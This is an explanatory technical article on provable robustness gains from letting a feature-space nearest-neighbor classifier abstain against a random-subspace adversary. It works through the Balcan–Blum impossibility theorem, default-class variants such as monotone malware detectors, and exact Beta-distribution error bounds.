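# Provable gains from abstention against attacks on learned feature representations

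## The adversary, the abstaining nearest-neighbor rule and what counts as an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Many defenses try to keep small changes in the input from causing large changes in the network's internal response. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that these large changes will sometimes happen and that the classifier must handle them. Its classifier may abstain, answering "don't know" instead of giving a label. The paper proves that the option to abstain makes it possible to defend against a certain kind of attacker who defeats every classifier that must always answer.

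A network that classifies images works in two stages. First, many layers turn the input x, a list of n1 numbers, into a feature vector F(x), a shorter list of n2 numbers usually taken from the last hidden layer. A simple final stage then assigns a label to the vector, typically by checking which side of a flat boundary it falls on. The space of these vectors is the feature space. Balcan and colleagues keep the trained map F and change only the final stage, so a user can apply their rule to an existing network.

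The work first appeared as a preprint in October 2020, titled *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. An intermediate version in 2022 was titled *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?*, and the journal version was published in 2023 under a third title. The central claims stayed the same. The journal abstract adds a connection to strategic classification, where people change their observable features to get the result they want from a classifier.

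### How a small change becomes a large movement

A map F is L-Lipschitz if it stretches no distance by more than a factor L:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If L is small, an attacker who can change the input only slightly can move the features only slightly. The inequality gives no useful protection if L is huge or no finite L exists.

Two mechanisms make L large. One is the number of inputs. A photograph at the usual resolution for image networks has 150,528 pixel values. A unit in the first layer might add up all of them, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes every value by one part in 255, choosing each sign to match the weight, the sum moves by about 59. The same change with random signs would typically move it by about 0.15, nearly 400 times less.

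The other mechanism is depth. The most a linear layer can stretch any distance is a factor called the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases distances. So the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on L for the whole chain. For ten layers with norm 3, that bound is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A network reaches it only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

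A ReLU network therefore always has a finite L, and "non-Lipschitz" means that L is too large to be useful. Computing L exactly is NP-hard. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded it above by the product over layers and below by the steepest local stretching at any training point they sampled. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true value near the data is probably close to the lower bound. In a toy problem small enough to search densely, the bounds were 136 and 389, and the search found 144. This suggests that the stretching attackers meet in practice is large but far below the product over layers.

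Transformers, the architecture behind most current large models, are harder to bound in theory. Their self-attention layers multiply inputs by one another, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, although *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that one does exist when the inputs stay within a bounded region. Training can force the constant down, but this lowers accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse and Hess (2025) trained a language model of 145 million parameters with a bound below 10 and got 21% accuracy on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but an upper bound that large is useless as a certificate.

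Direct measurements also show features moving. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) applied the fast gradient sign method to small photographs, nudging every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The feature vectors from CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions, shifted visibly even for small nudges, and further as the nudges grew. Features can also move without an attacker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes to images, and found that six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to them.

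None of these results gives a defender a trustworthy, useful limit on how far an attack can push the features of a standard network. Balcan and colleagues don't need one because they allow the attack to move the features any distance.

### The random-subspace adversary

An attacker who could move the features any distance in any direction would be unbeatable. He could set the attacked point exactly on top of a training point from another class, and nothing in the features would then tell the two apart. Some restriction is necessary, and Balcan and colleagues restrict the directions. The game runs in this order:

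1. The defender fixes the feature map F and the classifier h.
2. A test point x with true label y arrives from the data distribution D.
3. Chance picks a subspace S of dimension n3 in the n2-dimensional feature space, uniformly among all such subspaces.
4. The adversary, who knows h, F, x, y and S, picks any vector v in S, however long.
5. The classifier receives F(x) + v and answers. The correct answer is still y.

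For n3 = 1, S is a line in a random direction, and the adversary may move the feature vector any distance along it in either direction. For n3 = 2, S is a plane. In general, a uniformly random S consists of all linear combinations of n3 independent Gaussian noise vectors. The proofs do not depend on exact uniformity. In slides for a 2024 talk, *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues mention that the adversary may even choose the distribution of directions, provided that it is smooth, which rules out putting all the probability on a few directions.

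Step 5 implicitly assumes that the attacker changes the input only slightly, so that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. "Cat" therefore remains the right answer even if the picture's feature vector ends up among those of dogs. The length of v depends on the network and does not measure how much the picture changed.

The slides compare the model to smoothed analysis, a method that Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, introduced to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice although contrived inputs can make it extremely slow. In smoothed analysis the adversary picks the worst input he can find, random noise then shifts it slightly, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. Both models use randomness to keep the adversary from aiming perfectly, but they put the moves in opposite orders:

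- smoothed analysis: the maximum over inputs of the average over noise;
- random-subspace adversary: the average over subspaces of the maximum over moves within the subspace.

An adversary who sees the draw before he moves can tailor his move to it. For the same draws and the same available moves, he does at least as well as an adversary who moves first, because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. A guarantee against him is therefore harder to get. Every positive result in the theory depends on his being unable to influence the draw.

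### A map that behaves well on every natural input

Balcan and colleagues give an example of a network that works properly on ordinary data but still lets an attacker move without limit along a random line. In the example, every natural input has whole-number coordinates. The feature map handles whole numbers sensibly, but it stretches any fractional part enormously along a random vector.

One simple map of this kind, with as many features as inputs, is

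F(x) = [x] + M · s(x) · v,

where [x] is x with each coordinate rounded to the nearest whole number, s(x) is the sum of what the rounding took off, v is a random vector of length 1, and M is a huge number, say a million. On natural data s(x) is zero, so F(x) = x. The inputs (3, 7) and (4, 7) have feature vectors at distance 1, and no test on natural data would turn up anything strange.

If an attacker changes (3, 7) to (3.001, 7), the rounded part stays the same and s(x) becomes 0.001, so the feature vector moves 1,000 units along v. Lowering the coordinate moves it in the opposite direction. With changes of at most 0.001, the attacker can reach every point within 1,000 units of F(x) on the line through F(x) in direction v, and increasing M extends this range without limit. This attacker is the random-subspace adversary with n3 = 1. If the map stretches the fractional parts of different coordinates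 along different random vectors, the attacker gets a subspace of higher dimension.

The example also helps explain the other assumptions. A change of a thousandth leaves the whole numbers intact, so it cannot change the label if the label depends only on them. No training point has a fractional part, so the training data don't constrain v. The direction the network ends up with is therefore accidental, and it is reasonable to model it as random. But the example was built to fit the assumptions, and whether the directions open to an adversary in a real trained network resemble random draws is an important empirical question.

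### The thresholded nearest-neighbor rule

The defense is a small change to one of the oldest classifiers there is. A plain nearest-neighbor classifier finds the training point closest to the test point and copies its label. Balcan and colleagues add two parameters, a threshold τ and an outlier-removal distance σ. The preparation takes two steps:

1. Run every training input through F and store the feature vectors with their labels.
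2. Delete every training point that lies closer than σ to a training point of another class.

For each new input the rule then does the following:

3. Take the feature vector z, which an attacker may have moved, and find the nearest training point that survived step 2.
4. If that point lies within distance τ of z, return its label. Otherwise answer "don't know".

(The paper's prose allows a distance of exactly τ and its pseudocode does not. This matters only for exact ties.)

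The rule assigns a label only within the threshold distance τ of a surviving training point and abstains everywhere else. Because the adversary can move the test point any distance, most of the points he can reach are far from all training data. To cause an error, he must bring the test point within τ of a training point from the wrong class. How often a random subspace makes this possible depends on τ, the dimensions n2 and n3, and the separation r, which is the distance from the unattacked test point to the nearest training point of a different class.

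The second parameter, σ, deals with training data that are not cleanly separated. For example, the feature vector of a cat picture mislabelled "dog" sits among the cats, so the adversary could easily move any nearby cat into the ball around it and get a wrong answer. Step 2 removes every training point closer than σ to a point with a different label. This removes the mislabelled picture, but also the correctly labelled cats within that distance, so a large σ discards good data as well as bad. With σ = 0, the step removes nothing. With σ at least 2τ, balls of different classes cannot overlap, since the surviving points of different classes lie at least σ apart.

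### Counting errors and abstentions

Two numbers describe how well the rule does. Write ⊥ for "don't know". The robust error at a test point x with label y is the probability, over the draw of S, that the adversary can find a wrong label somewhere in his subspace:

E_adv(x, y) = Pr over S [ some v in S has h(F(x) + v) ≠ y and h(F(x) + v) ≠ ⊥ ].

The robust error of the classifier, E_adv, is the average of this over test points from D. The natural abstention rate involves no adversary:

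D_nat = Pr over x from D [ h(F(x)) = ⊥ ].

Natural error is the share of unattacked inputs that get a wrong label. Robust error is never smaller than natural error, because every subspace contains the zero vector, so the adversary can always leave the point unchanged.

Suppose that feature space is a plane and the adversary can move a test point along a random line through it (n2 = 2, n3 = 1). There are two training points, a cat at (0, 0) and a dog at (10, 0). With τ = 1 and σ = 2, the rule keeps both training points. The true label of all three test points is cat. If a test point is at distance r from the dog, a random line through it passes within τ of the dog with probability (2/π) · arcsin(τ/r).

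| Test point (true label: cat) | Distance to dog | Answer without attack | Chance that the adversary gets "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 9.5 | cat | 6.7% |
| (4, 0) | 6 | don't know | 10.7% |
| (9.5, 0) | 0.5 | dog | 100% |

The natural abstention rate is one third, from the middle point alone. The natural error is also one third, from the last point, where the adversary succeeds on every draw without moving the point. The robust error is the average of the last column, about 39%. The middle point contributes to both the abstention rate and the robust error, because the rule abstains on it without an attack, but on roughly one line in nine the adversary can move it into the dog's ball and get a wrong label.

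Without the threshold, the rule must always copy its nearest neighbor, so the abstention rate drops to zero. The robust error rises to 100%, because every line except an exactly vertical one eventually crosses into the half of the plane where the dog is nearer. The impossibility theorem shows that no other classifier can avoid this problem without abstaining. With the threshold, the odds of a successful attack also fall quickly as dimensions are added. The error bound relies on the fact that a random line hits a given ball fairly often in a plane but almost never in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

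Robust error and the natural abstention rate mean little separately. A rule that always abstains has a robust error of zero and is useless. In the example, every line extends past both balls, so the adversary can make the rule abstain on any of the three test points. Neither measure counts these forced abstentions, because a robust error requires a wrong label and the natural abstention rate covers only unattacked inputs. Leaving them out is reasonable if an abstention just sends the case to a human reviewer, but much less so if the attacker's goal was to cause the abstention.

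## Deciding whether abstention is necessary

Somebody has to deal with the inputs that a classifier leaves unlabeled, so a defender should first ask whether a better-shaped boundary between the classes would make abstention unnecessary. A better boundary would not be enough against the random-subspace adversary, however neatly the classes cluster in feature space. Balcan and colleagues prove this for an adversary who gets a single random direction, using little more than a comparison of volumes.

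### The impossibility theorem

Take any feature map F, any data distribution D, any δ > 0, and any classifier h that gives every point of feature space one of two or more labels. Then at least one class y* has the following property. For at least a share 1 − δ of the points x in class y*,

Pr over v [ some t > 0 has h(F(x) + t·v) ≠ y* ] ≥ 1/2 − δ,

where v is a uniformly random vector of length 1. This is Theorem 1 in the 2020 preprint and Theorem 3.1 in the journal version.

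The class y* is chosen after the classifier is fixed, so a defender can influence which class is vulnerable but cannot protect every class. The theorem covers linear boundaries, nearest-neighbor rules and deep networks, and it assumes nothing about how far apart the classes are. It also covers higher-dimensional attacks, since a random subspace of any dimension n3 ≥ 1 contains a random direction.

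The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a radius r_δ so large that, in every class, at least a share 1 − δ of the feature vectors lie within r_δ of the origin.
2. Choose a much larger radius R, so large that a ball of radius R shifted by r_δ still shares at least 1 − δ of its volume with the unshifted ball.
3. Let B be the ball of radius R around the origin. The classifier divides B among the classes. Let y* be any class that gets at most half of the volume.
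4. A point drawn uniformly from B then has a label other than y* with probability at least 1/2.
5. Take a test point x of class y* whose feature vector lies within r_δ of the origin, and let B_x be the ball of radius R around F(x). At most a share δ of B_x lies outside B. A point z drawn uniformly from B_x therefore has a label other than y* with probability at least 1/2 − δ.
6. A ball looks the same in every direction from its center, so the direction from F(x) to z is uniformly random. Drawing z amounts to drawing a direction v and then a distance t. Whenever z has a wrong label, an adversary who was given v can reach it by moving the distance t.

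The last step depends on the classifier being forced to answer. If it may abstain, it can answer "don't know" on nearly all of B, and a random point with a label other than y* then usually causes no error.

The value of δ matters only if the adversary's reach is finite. A smaller δ requires a larger ball, but an adversary with unlimited reach can use a ball of any size. Since there are finitely many classes, at least one occupies at most half of the ball for arbitrarily small δ. The unlimited adversary wins with probability at least 1/2 on almost every point of that class.

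### One direction or a whole line

In the theorem, the adversary can move forward along v but not backward. A flat boundary shows where the 1/2 comes from. From any point on the cat side, half of all directions eventually cross the boundary and the other half never do.

The random-subspace adversary with n3 = 1 can move along v or −v, so it crosses a flat boundary with probability 1, as in the earlier example with one cat and one dog. A linear classifier therefore has a robust error of 100% on both classes in this model, and Balcan and colleagues measured the same error on trained networks.

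Bending the boundary can help protect one class. If the defender wraps it around the dogs, many lines from a cat will miss the dogs' region. But the more tightly he wraps it, the more likely a line from a dog is to cross into the cats' region. Balcan and colleagues use a drawing of this trade-off to motivate the theorem, which extends it to boundaries of every shape.

### How many classes lose

In step 3, y* can be any class that covers at most half of the ball. At most one class can cover more than half, so at least K − 1 of the K classes qualify. For example, a classifier for ten kinds of animal has at least nine vulnerable classes.

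The same proof gives a stronger bound for classes that get less than half of the ball. If class y gets a share p, the adversary succeeds on nearly all of y's points with probability at least 1 − p − δ. With ten classes of equal share, this probability is at least 0.9 − δ for each class.

Averaging this bound over the data leads to a conclusion that the theorem leaves implicit. Let q_y be the share of class y in the data and p_y its share of the ball. As δ shrinks, the lower bound on the robust error approaches

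1 − (q_1·p_1 + … + q_K·p_K).

The shares p_y add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is an average of the q's and cannot exceed the largest of them. The robust error is therefore at least 1 minus the share of the most common class. A classifier that always returns the most common label has exactly this robust error, so no classifier without abstention can beat a constant answer against an adversary with unlimited reach.

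### Replacing "don't know" with a default class

The bound does not determine how the defender distributes the losses, and a small change to the thresholded nearest-neighbor rule makes that distribution as one-sided as possible. The modified rule keeps the balls of radius τ around the training points but outputs "cat" wherever the original rule would abstain.

If the classifier answers "cat" wherever it would have abstained, cats are as safe as under the abstaining rule, because they can be mislabeled only inside a ball around a training point of another class. Every other class is fully exposed, because there are finitely many balls and any line eventually leaves all of them. An attacker can therefore get a dog labeled "cat" by moving its features far enough along a line.

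The table compares four final stages for two equally common classes, assuming many feature dimensions and a wide separation relative to τ.

| Final stage | Robust error on cats | Robust error on dogs | Answer on an unattacked dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cat" | 0% | 100% | cat |
| Flat boundary between the classes | 100% | 100% | dog |
| Balls around training points, "cat" elsewhere | near 0% | 100% | dog, if near a training dog |
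| Balls around training points, "don't know" elsewhere | near 0% | near 0% | dog, if near a training dog |

The third rule has an overall robust error of about 50%, close to the minimum for any classifier that must answer. It is much more useful than the constant answer because it still recognizes most unattacked dogs. The construction also shows that "at least K − 1 classes" cannot be strengthened to "all K classes", because the claim can fail for one class.

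### When one safe class is enough

Sacrificing the other classes is acceptable if attackers have no reason to attack them. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, argue that many practical problems are like this. Spammers try to make spam look legitimate, but nobody disguises a legitimate email as spam. They make the same argument for malware, malicious network traffic, hate speech, insurance claims and financial fraud. In each case, attackers try to disguise members of only one class, which the paper calls "sensitive".

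The default label should then be the sensitive one. A malware detector would label as malware everything that is not close to a known harmless program. An attacker who moves malware a long way in a random direction almost certainly ends up in the default region, where the detector still flags it. The drawback is false alarms, because the detector also flags harmless programs unlike any in the training data, where the abstaining rule would abstain. These false alarms are also a security risk if someone gains from having a harmless program blocked, such as a competitor's.

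Pfrommer and colleagues build a less drastic version of this asymmetry. Their classifier computes a convex function of some simple features and assigns the sensitive label wherever the function is positive. The other class therefore occupies a convex region of feature space, and the sensitive class occupies the rest. Because the function is convex, a simple formula gives how far an attacker can change a sensitive input, in any direction, before the label could flip. A threshold parameter shifts the balance between the classes. At one extreme, the classifier always assigns the sensitive label, which protects that class against changes of any size but misclassifies every input from the other class.

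In a recent case from Android malware detection, this kind of protection has little downside. Attackers often add harmless-looking code to a malicious app and leave its working parts unchanged. This easily beats detectors that add up the evidence for and against, since enough harmless features outweigh the malicious ones. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a monotone detector, whose malware score can never fall when an app gains features. The detector converts each feature of an app into a vector, keeps the largest value in each coordinate, and feeds the result to a final stage whose output never decreases when its inputs grow.

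None of the five families of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried got malware past the detector, and it had the best F1 score under attack of all the detectors they compared (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct). Earlier monotone detectors lost more performance for the same protection. Herzog and colleagues cite one whose detection rate fell by about 13% because harmless features could no longer count in an app's favor. The guarantee covers only added features, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who removes or obfuscates features. Adding features to a harmless app could still move its classification toward "malware", but its developer has no reason to seek that result.

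A default class does not solve the problem when errors in both directions are dangerous. For example, a driving system must not mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign or brake hard in fast traffic for a stop sign that isn't there. A default class can still work when there are more than two classes. A defender separating harmless programs from ten families of malware can treat all ten as a single sensitive class if confusing one family with another does no harm.

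### How far the adversary has to move

The proof needs a large ball but not an infinite one, so it also gives a distance at which an adversary is sure to succeed. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* sets

R = r_δ · √n2 / δ.

With n2 = 512 features and δ = 0.05, R is about 453 times r_δ, the distance from the origin within which 95% of the natural data lie. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a typical random point in B_x is almost R away from F(x). To guarantee a 45% chance of winning on 95% of a class, the adversary must be able to move a feature vector hundreds of times farther than r_δ.

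The factor √n2 comes from the geometry of high-dimensional balls. A random point in the ball is about R from the center, but typically only about R/√n2 from it along any single axis. A ball shifted by r_δ therefore overlaps most of the original only if r_δ is small compared with R/√n2, and the formula makes it smaller by the factor δ. This R is larger than necessary, since a direct calculation of the overlap shows that about 180 times r_δ would be enough here.

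Attacks that move a point those distances work against every possible classifier, including one built to keep wrong labels far from the data. Much smaller movements are enough to cross an ordinary flat boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attackers who look for the smallest successful change within a random subspace. They proved that the distance to a flat boundary along a random line is typically about √d times the margin, where d is the dimension of the space and the margin is the shortest distance from the point to the boundary. This is because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to any given flat boundary, so most of the movement runs alongside it.

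For 512 features, √d is about 23. The distance varies a lot between lines, and along half of them it is more than about 34 margins. If the adversary can move within a random subspace of dimension m, the typical distance falls to √(d/m) margins, which is only about four when m is 32 and d is 512. Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to slightly curved boundaries, and their estimates matched their measurements on the image networks of the time. They studied changes to the input, but the geometry is the same in feature space.

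If an adversary's reach is shorter than a point's margin, the adversary can never move that point across the boundary, so a linear classifier that is correct on the natural data has zero robust error. Even a reach well beyond the margin may rarely succeed along a single random line. With 512 features, a reach of ten times the margin succeeds on about 2% of lines, and a reach of five times the margin succeeds on fewer than one in 100,000. The impossibility theorem does not cover adversaries with such short reaches, because its proof assumes the adversary can reach random points from a ball of radius R, and most of those points are too far away for them.

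### What abstention gains against short-range attacks

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that abstention has a limited benefit against attacks of limited size. If a classifier with abstention labels natural inputs correctly and never gives a wrong label within distance ε of them, then there is also a classifier without abstention that withstands attacks of size up to ε/2.

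Given a possibly attacked input x′, an exhaustive search looks for an input within ε/2 of x′ that the abstaining classifier labels, and returns that label. If the attack moved the original input x by at most ε/2, the search can at least find x itself. Any other input it finds is within ε of x, so its label cannot be wrong. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that, ignoring computation time, abstention increases the attack distance a classifier can withstand by at most a factor of two.

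Tramèr used the result to check 14 published defenses that detect attacked inputs. He found that 12 of them, if they worked as reported, would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. Anyone who reports a large gain from abstention against short-range attacks should run the same check.

This does not contradict Balcan and colleagues, whose adversary can move without limit but only in a random subspace. A defender searching backward from an attacked feature vector would not know which subspace the attack had used. He would have to search in all directions and at all distances, and would soon find training points of the wrong classes. Tramèr's argument holds only if the attacker could also have reached every point the search finds, and here the attacker could not have reached most of them.

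The impossibility theorem also applies only to classifiers that receive just the feature vector. In the example of the map that stretches fractional parts, a defender who can see the input can round every coordinate to the nearest whole number before computing the features. This undoes the attack completely, so he never needs to abstain. Real data seldom allow such a clean repair, but abstention becomes necessary only once the defender has accepted the feature map as it is and cannot correct the input first.

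### Attacks on single coordinates

Whether abstention is necessary depends on the directions in which an adversary can move a feature vector, as well as how far. Balcan and colleagues show this with an adversary who can change any one coordinate by any amount. Suppose there are three features, with all positive examples at (1, 1, 1) and all negative examples at (−1, −1, −1). A majority-vote classifier labels a point "positive" if at least two coordinates are above zero and "negative" otherwise. It classifies every attacked example correctly without abstaining, because the adversary leaves two coordinates unchanged.

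If the adversary changes one coordinate of a positive example, the other two are still 1, so the vote stays positive. The same reasoning applies to negative examples. This classifier never abstains, yet it has zero robust error against an adversary who can choose any one coordinate and change it by any amount. Two features would not be enough, because changing the second coordinate of (1, 1) or the first coordinate of (−1, −1) can produce (1, −1), and no single label for that point is correct in both cases.

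The volume proof does not apply because a random direction has probability zero of lying along one of the three coordinate axes. The same majority vote fails against a random line because moving along it changes all three coordinates at once, leaving no unchanged majority. Far out along v, the coordinates have the same signs as those of v, and far out along −v they have the opposite signs. One end therefore has a negative majority and the other a positive one, so the adversary can change the classification of any example by moving it along such a line.

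*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) also covers attacks that change a few coordinates by unlimited amounts, but in the input, and shows that they usually succeed. In the simplest setting, 20 flat boundaries divide the input space into more than a million cells. With more than about 250 input coordinates, changing two is typically enough to move any point into any chosen cell.

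The reasoning resembles the argument about random lines. If the attacker moves far enough along a direction d, only d determines which side of each boundary he ends up on. With 20 boundaries there are 2²⁰ combinations of sides, about a million. By moving along a single coordinate, the attacker can reach only two of these, so if he could change just one coordinate, he would need around a million to choose from. By changing two coordinates, he can reach 40 combinations per pair, and 250 coordinates form more than 31,000 pairs, for a total of over 1.2 million. Some of these combinations coincide, and in a simulation with 250 coordinates the pairs covered about 35% of all combinations. This share rises quickly toward 100% as the number of coordinates grows.

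This appears to conflict with the majority vote, which no single-coordinate attack can beat. But Shamir and colleagues assume boundaries in general position, where each coordinate affects the attacker's position relative to every boundary. In the majority vote, each boundary depends on only one coordinate, so changing that coordinate changes only one vote. Shamir and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which two cells are arranged so that an attacker must change every coordinate to get from one to the other. Attacks on a few coordinates therefore defeat typical classifiers, whereas long movements in random directions defeat every classifier that cannot abstain.

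For neural networks with m classes, Shamir and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs to change about m input coordinates. Their method starts from the input under attack and any input of the target class, and follows the network's m output scores along the straight line between them. At each step, it solves for the changes to the chosen coordinates that would produce the same scores. On a small network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, changing 11 pixels, one more than the number of classes, turned a 7 into any other digit. They found no successful attack that changed only 10. The pixel values could fall outside the range allowed in a real image, so the result describes the network's geometry more than practical attacks.

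Abstaining on low confidence would not stop this attack, because the attacked input gets exactly the same scores as a real example of the target class. A nearest-neighbor rule in feature space would be harder to fool. To reproduce a training point's feature vector, the attacker would have to match all n2 features instead of m scores. By the same count, the attacker would have to change about n2 input coordinates, which is most of the 784 pixels when there are 512 features.

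## Bounding how often the adversary succeeds

The robust error of the thresholded nearest-neighbor rule depends on how often a random subspace through the test point passes within τ of a training point from another class. With hundreds of feature dimensions, this almost never happens unless τ is close to the separation r or the adversary controls a large share of the dimensions.

### One random line

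Suppose n3 = 1 and a single training point of the wrong class lies at distance D from the test point, with D larger than τ. Let θ be the angle between the random line and the direction from the test point to the training point. The line comes no closer to the training point than D · sin θ, so the adversary can succeed only if sin θ ≤ τ/D. The lines that satisfy this condition form a double cone around the direction of the training point.

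We can see how few lines the cone contains by placing a hemisphere of radius 1 around the test point, with its pole facing the training point. Almost every line through the test point crosses the hemisphere exactly once, and the lines in the cone cross it in a cap around the pole. We then project the hemisphere straight down onto its flat base. The whole hemisphere covers a ball of radius 1 in n2 − 1 dimensions, and the cap covers a ball of radius τ/D, whose volume is a fraction (τ/D)^(n2−1) of the larger ball's.

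The cap's share of the hemisphere itself is smaller than that, because projection shrinks the steep surface near the rim much more than the surface near the pole, which is almost parallel to the base. So (τ/D)^(n2−1) is an upper bound on the adversary's chance of getting within τ of this one training point.

With m training points, the chance of reaching at least one is no more than the sum of the separate chances, a step known as a union bound. Every wrong-class point is at least r away, so

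E_adv(x, y) ≤ m · (τ/r)^(n2−1).

With 50,000 training points, 512 features and τ equal to half of r, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰. With only two features, the same formula gives 25,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* derives the same exponent by comparing the surface areas of two spheres with radii τ and D, but does not specify a constant that multiplies τ/r.

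### Subspaces of higher dimension

For general n3, Theorem 2 in the journal version assumes that τ is small compared with r√(1 − n3/n2) and gives

E_adv(x, y) ≤ m · ( cτ / (r√(1 − n3/n2)) )^(n2−n3) + m · c0^(n2−n3),

where c > 0 and c0 < 1 are constants that do not depend on the data or the dimensions. (The 2020 preprint prints the bound without the second term but still introduces c0.) The proof builds the random subspace one direction at a time:

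1. Draw a random direction v1. By moving along v1, the adversary can close the part of the gap to the training point that lies along v1. The rest of the gap lies in the n2 − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v1.
2. Draw v2 at random from those dimensions, then v3 from the dimensions perpendicular to both, and so on. Each direction typically removes an equal share of the original squared gap. After n3 − 1 directions, the remaining gap is therefore about D · √((n2 − n3 + 1)/n2).
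3. The last direction is a random line in a space of n2 − n3 + 1 dimensions. By the cone argument, it passes within τ of the training point with probability at most (τ / remaining gap)^(n2−n3).
4. Occasionally the earlier directions happen to remove far more than their share. The probability of this is exponentially small in n2 − n3, and it produces the term with c0.
5. A union bound over the m training points completes the proof.

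Each dimension that the adversary gains thus helps him twice: it shortens the gap, and it lowers the exponent.

A defender cannot compute the bound in Theorem 2 without knowing c and c0. Because of its second term, the bound also stays above a positive constant as τ goes to zero, although the true probability goes to zero. A standard tail estimate for random projections solves both problems by showing that the bound holds with c = √e, about 1.65, and without the second term.

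Theorem 4 is sharper for small τ/r. It uses the fact that only the angle between the subspace and the training point matters, so one may fix the subspace and let the training point's direction be random. The question becomes what share of a unit sphere's surface lies within τ/D of a fixed subspace of dimension n3 through its center. The lemma behind the theorem bounds this share by an expression in the surface areas of spheres, which simplifies to

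4 / ( (n2 − n3) · B((n2 − n3)/2, n3/2) ) · (τ/D)^(n2−n3).

Here B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of t^(a−1) · (1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The bound contains no unknown constant, but it still assumes that τ/D is small.

### The exact probability

The lemma's proof also contains what is needed for an exact answer. Let ρ be the distance from the training point to the adversary's subspace, divided by D. The proof shows that the density of ρ is proportional to

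ρ^(n2−n3−1) · (1 − ρ²)^((n3−2)/2).

Substituting t = ρ² turns this into the density of a well-known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters (n2 − n3)/2 and n3/2. So for any τ below D,

Pr[ the subspace passes within τ of the training point ] = Pr[ T ≤ (τ/D)² ], where T ~ Beta((n2 − n3)/2, n3/2).

To see why, let the direction of the training point be given by a vector of n2 independent Gaussian numbers, which points in a uniformly random direction. Let the adversary control the first n3 coordinates, so that he can cancel only those. The squared relative distance that remains is the sum of the last n2 − n3 squares divided by the sum of all n2 squares, and such a ratio has a Beta distribution.

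When n2 = 3 and n3 = 1, the parameters are 1 and 1/2, so the probability that T ≤ t is 1 − √(1 − t). For τ/D = 0.2, t is 0.04 and the probability is 1 − √0.96, or about 2.0%. The cone bound gives 0.2² = 4%. The lemma also gives 4% because its proof counts the same strip of surface twice, but the bound remains valid. When n2 = 2 and n3 = 1, the probability is (2/π) · arcsin(τ/D), as in the earlier example with one cat and one dog. When n3 = 2, it is exactly (τ/D)^(n2−2).

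Any statistics package can evaluate the Beta distribution, so a defender does not need the looser bounds. Evaluating it with r in place of D and multiplying by m gives an upper bound on the robust error at a test point. The true error may be lower, since most wrong-class points are farther away than r. Some attacked points may also end up closer to a training point of the correct class and still get the right label.

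### A sharp change near r√(1 − n3/n2)

The table gives the exact probability for a single training point and 512 features.

| τ/D | n3 = 1 | n3 = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.006% |
| 0.75 | 8 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 84% |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.14% | almost 100% |
| 0.999 | 31% | almost 100% |

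The average of T is 1 − n3/n2, and in high dimensions T is rarely far from it. The adversary's closest approach is therefore almost always near D√(1 − n3/n2), which is 0.999 D for n3 = 1 and 0.78 D for n3 = 200, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 D when n3 = 200. As the threshold rises from a little below this distance to a little above it, the adversary goes from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding.

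Even with 50,000 training points, the union bound on how often the adversary succeeds is only about 0.6% for τ = 0.973 r when n3 = 1, and for τ = 0.67 r when n3 = 200. By comparison, Theorem 2 with c = √e gives a bound below 100% for n3 = 200 only if τ is less than about 0.46 r.

For n3 = 1, the adversary has a substantial chance of success on a test point only if the point's separation r is smaller than τ or barely larger. Any large robust error that a defender measures against random lines must therefore come almost entirely from such points. To reduce it, the defender must lower τ, remove the training points that cause the small separations, or train features that keep the classes farther apart.

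### When there are too many training points

The union bound grows in proportion to m, while the chance for a single point shrinks exponentially in n2 − n3. When n2 − n3 is in the hundreds, no realistic training set is large enough to raise the bound appreciably. But if m is exponential in n2 − n3, the bound can exceed 1, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

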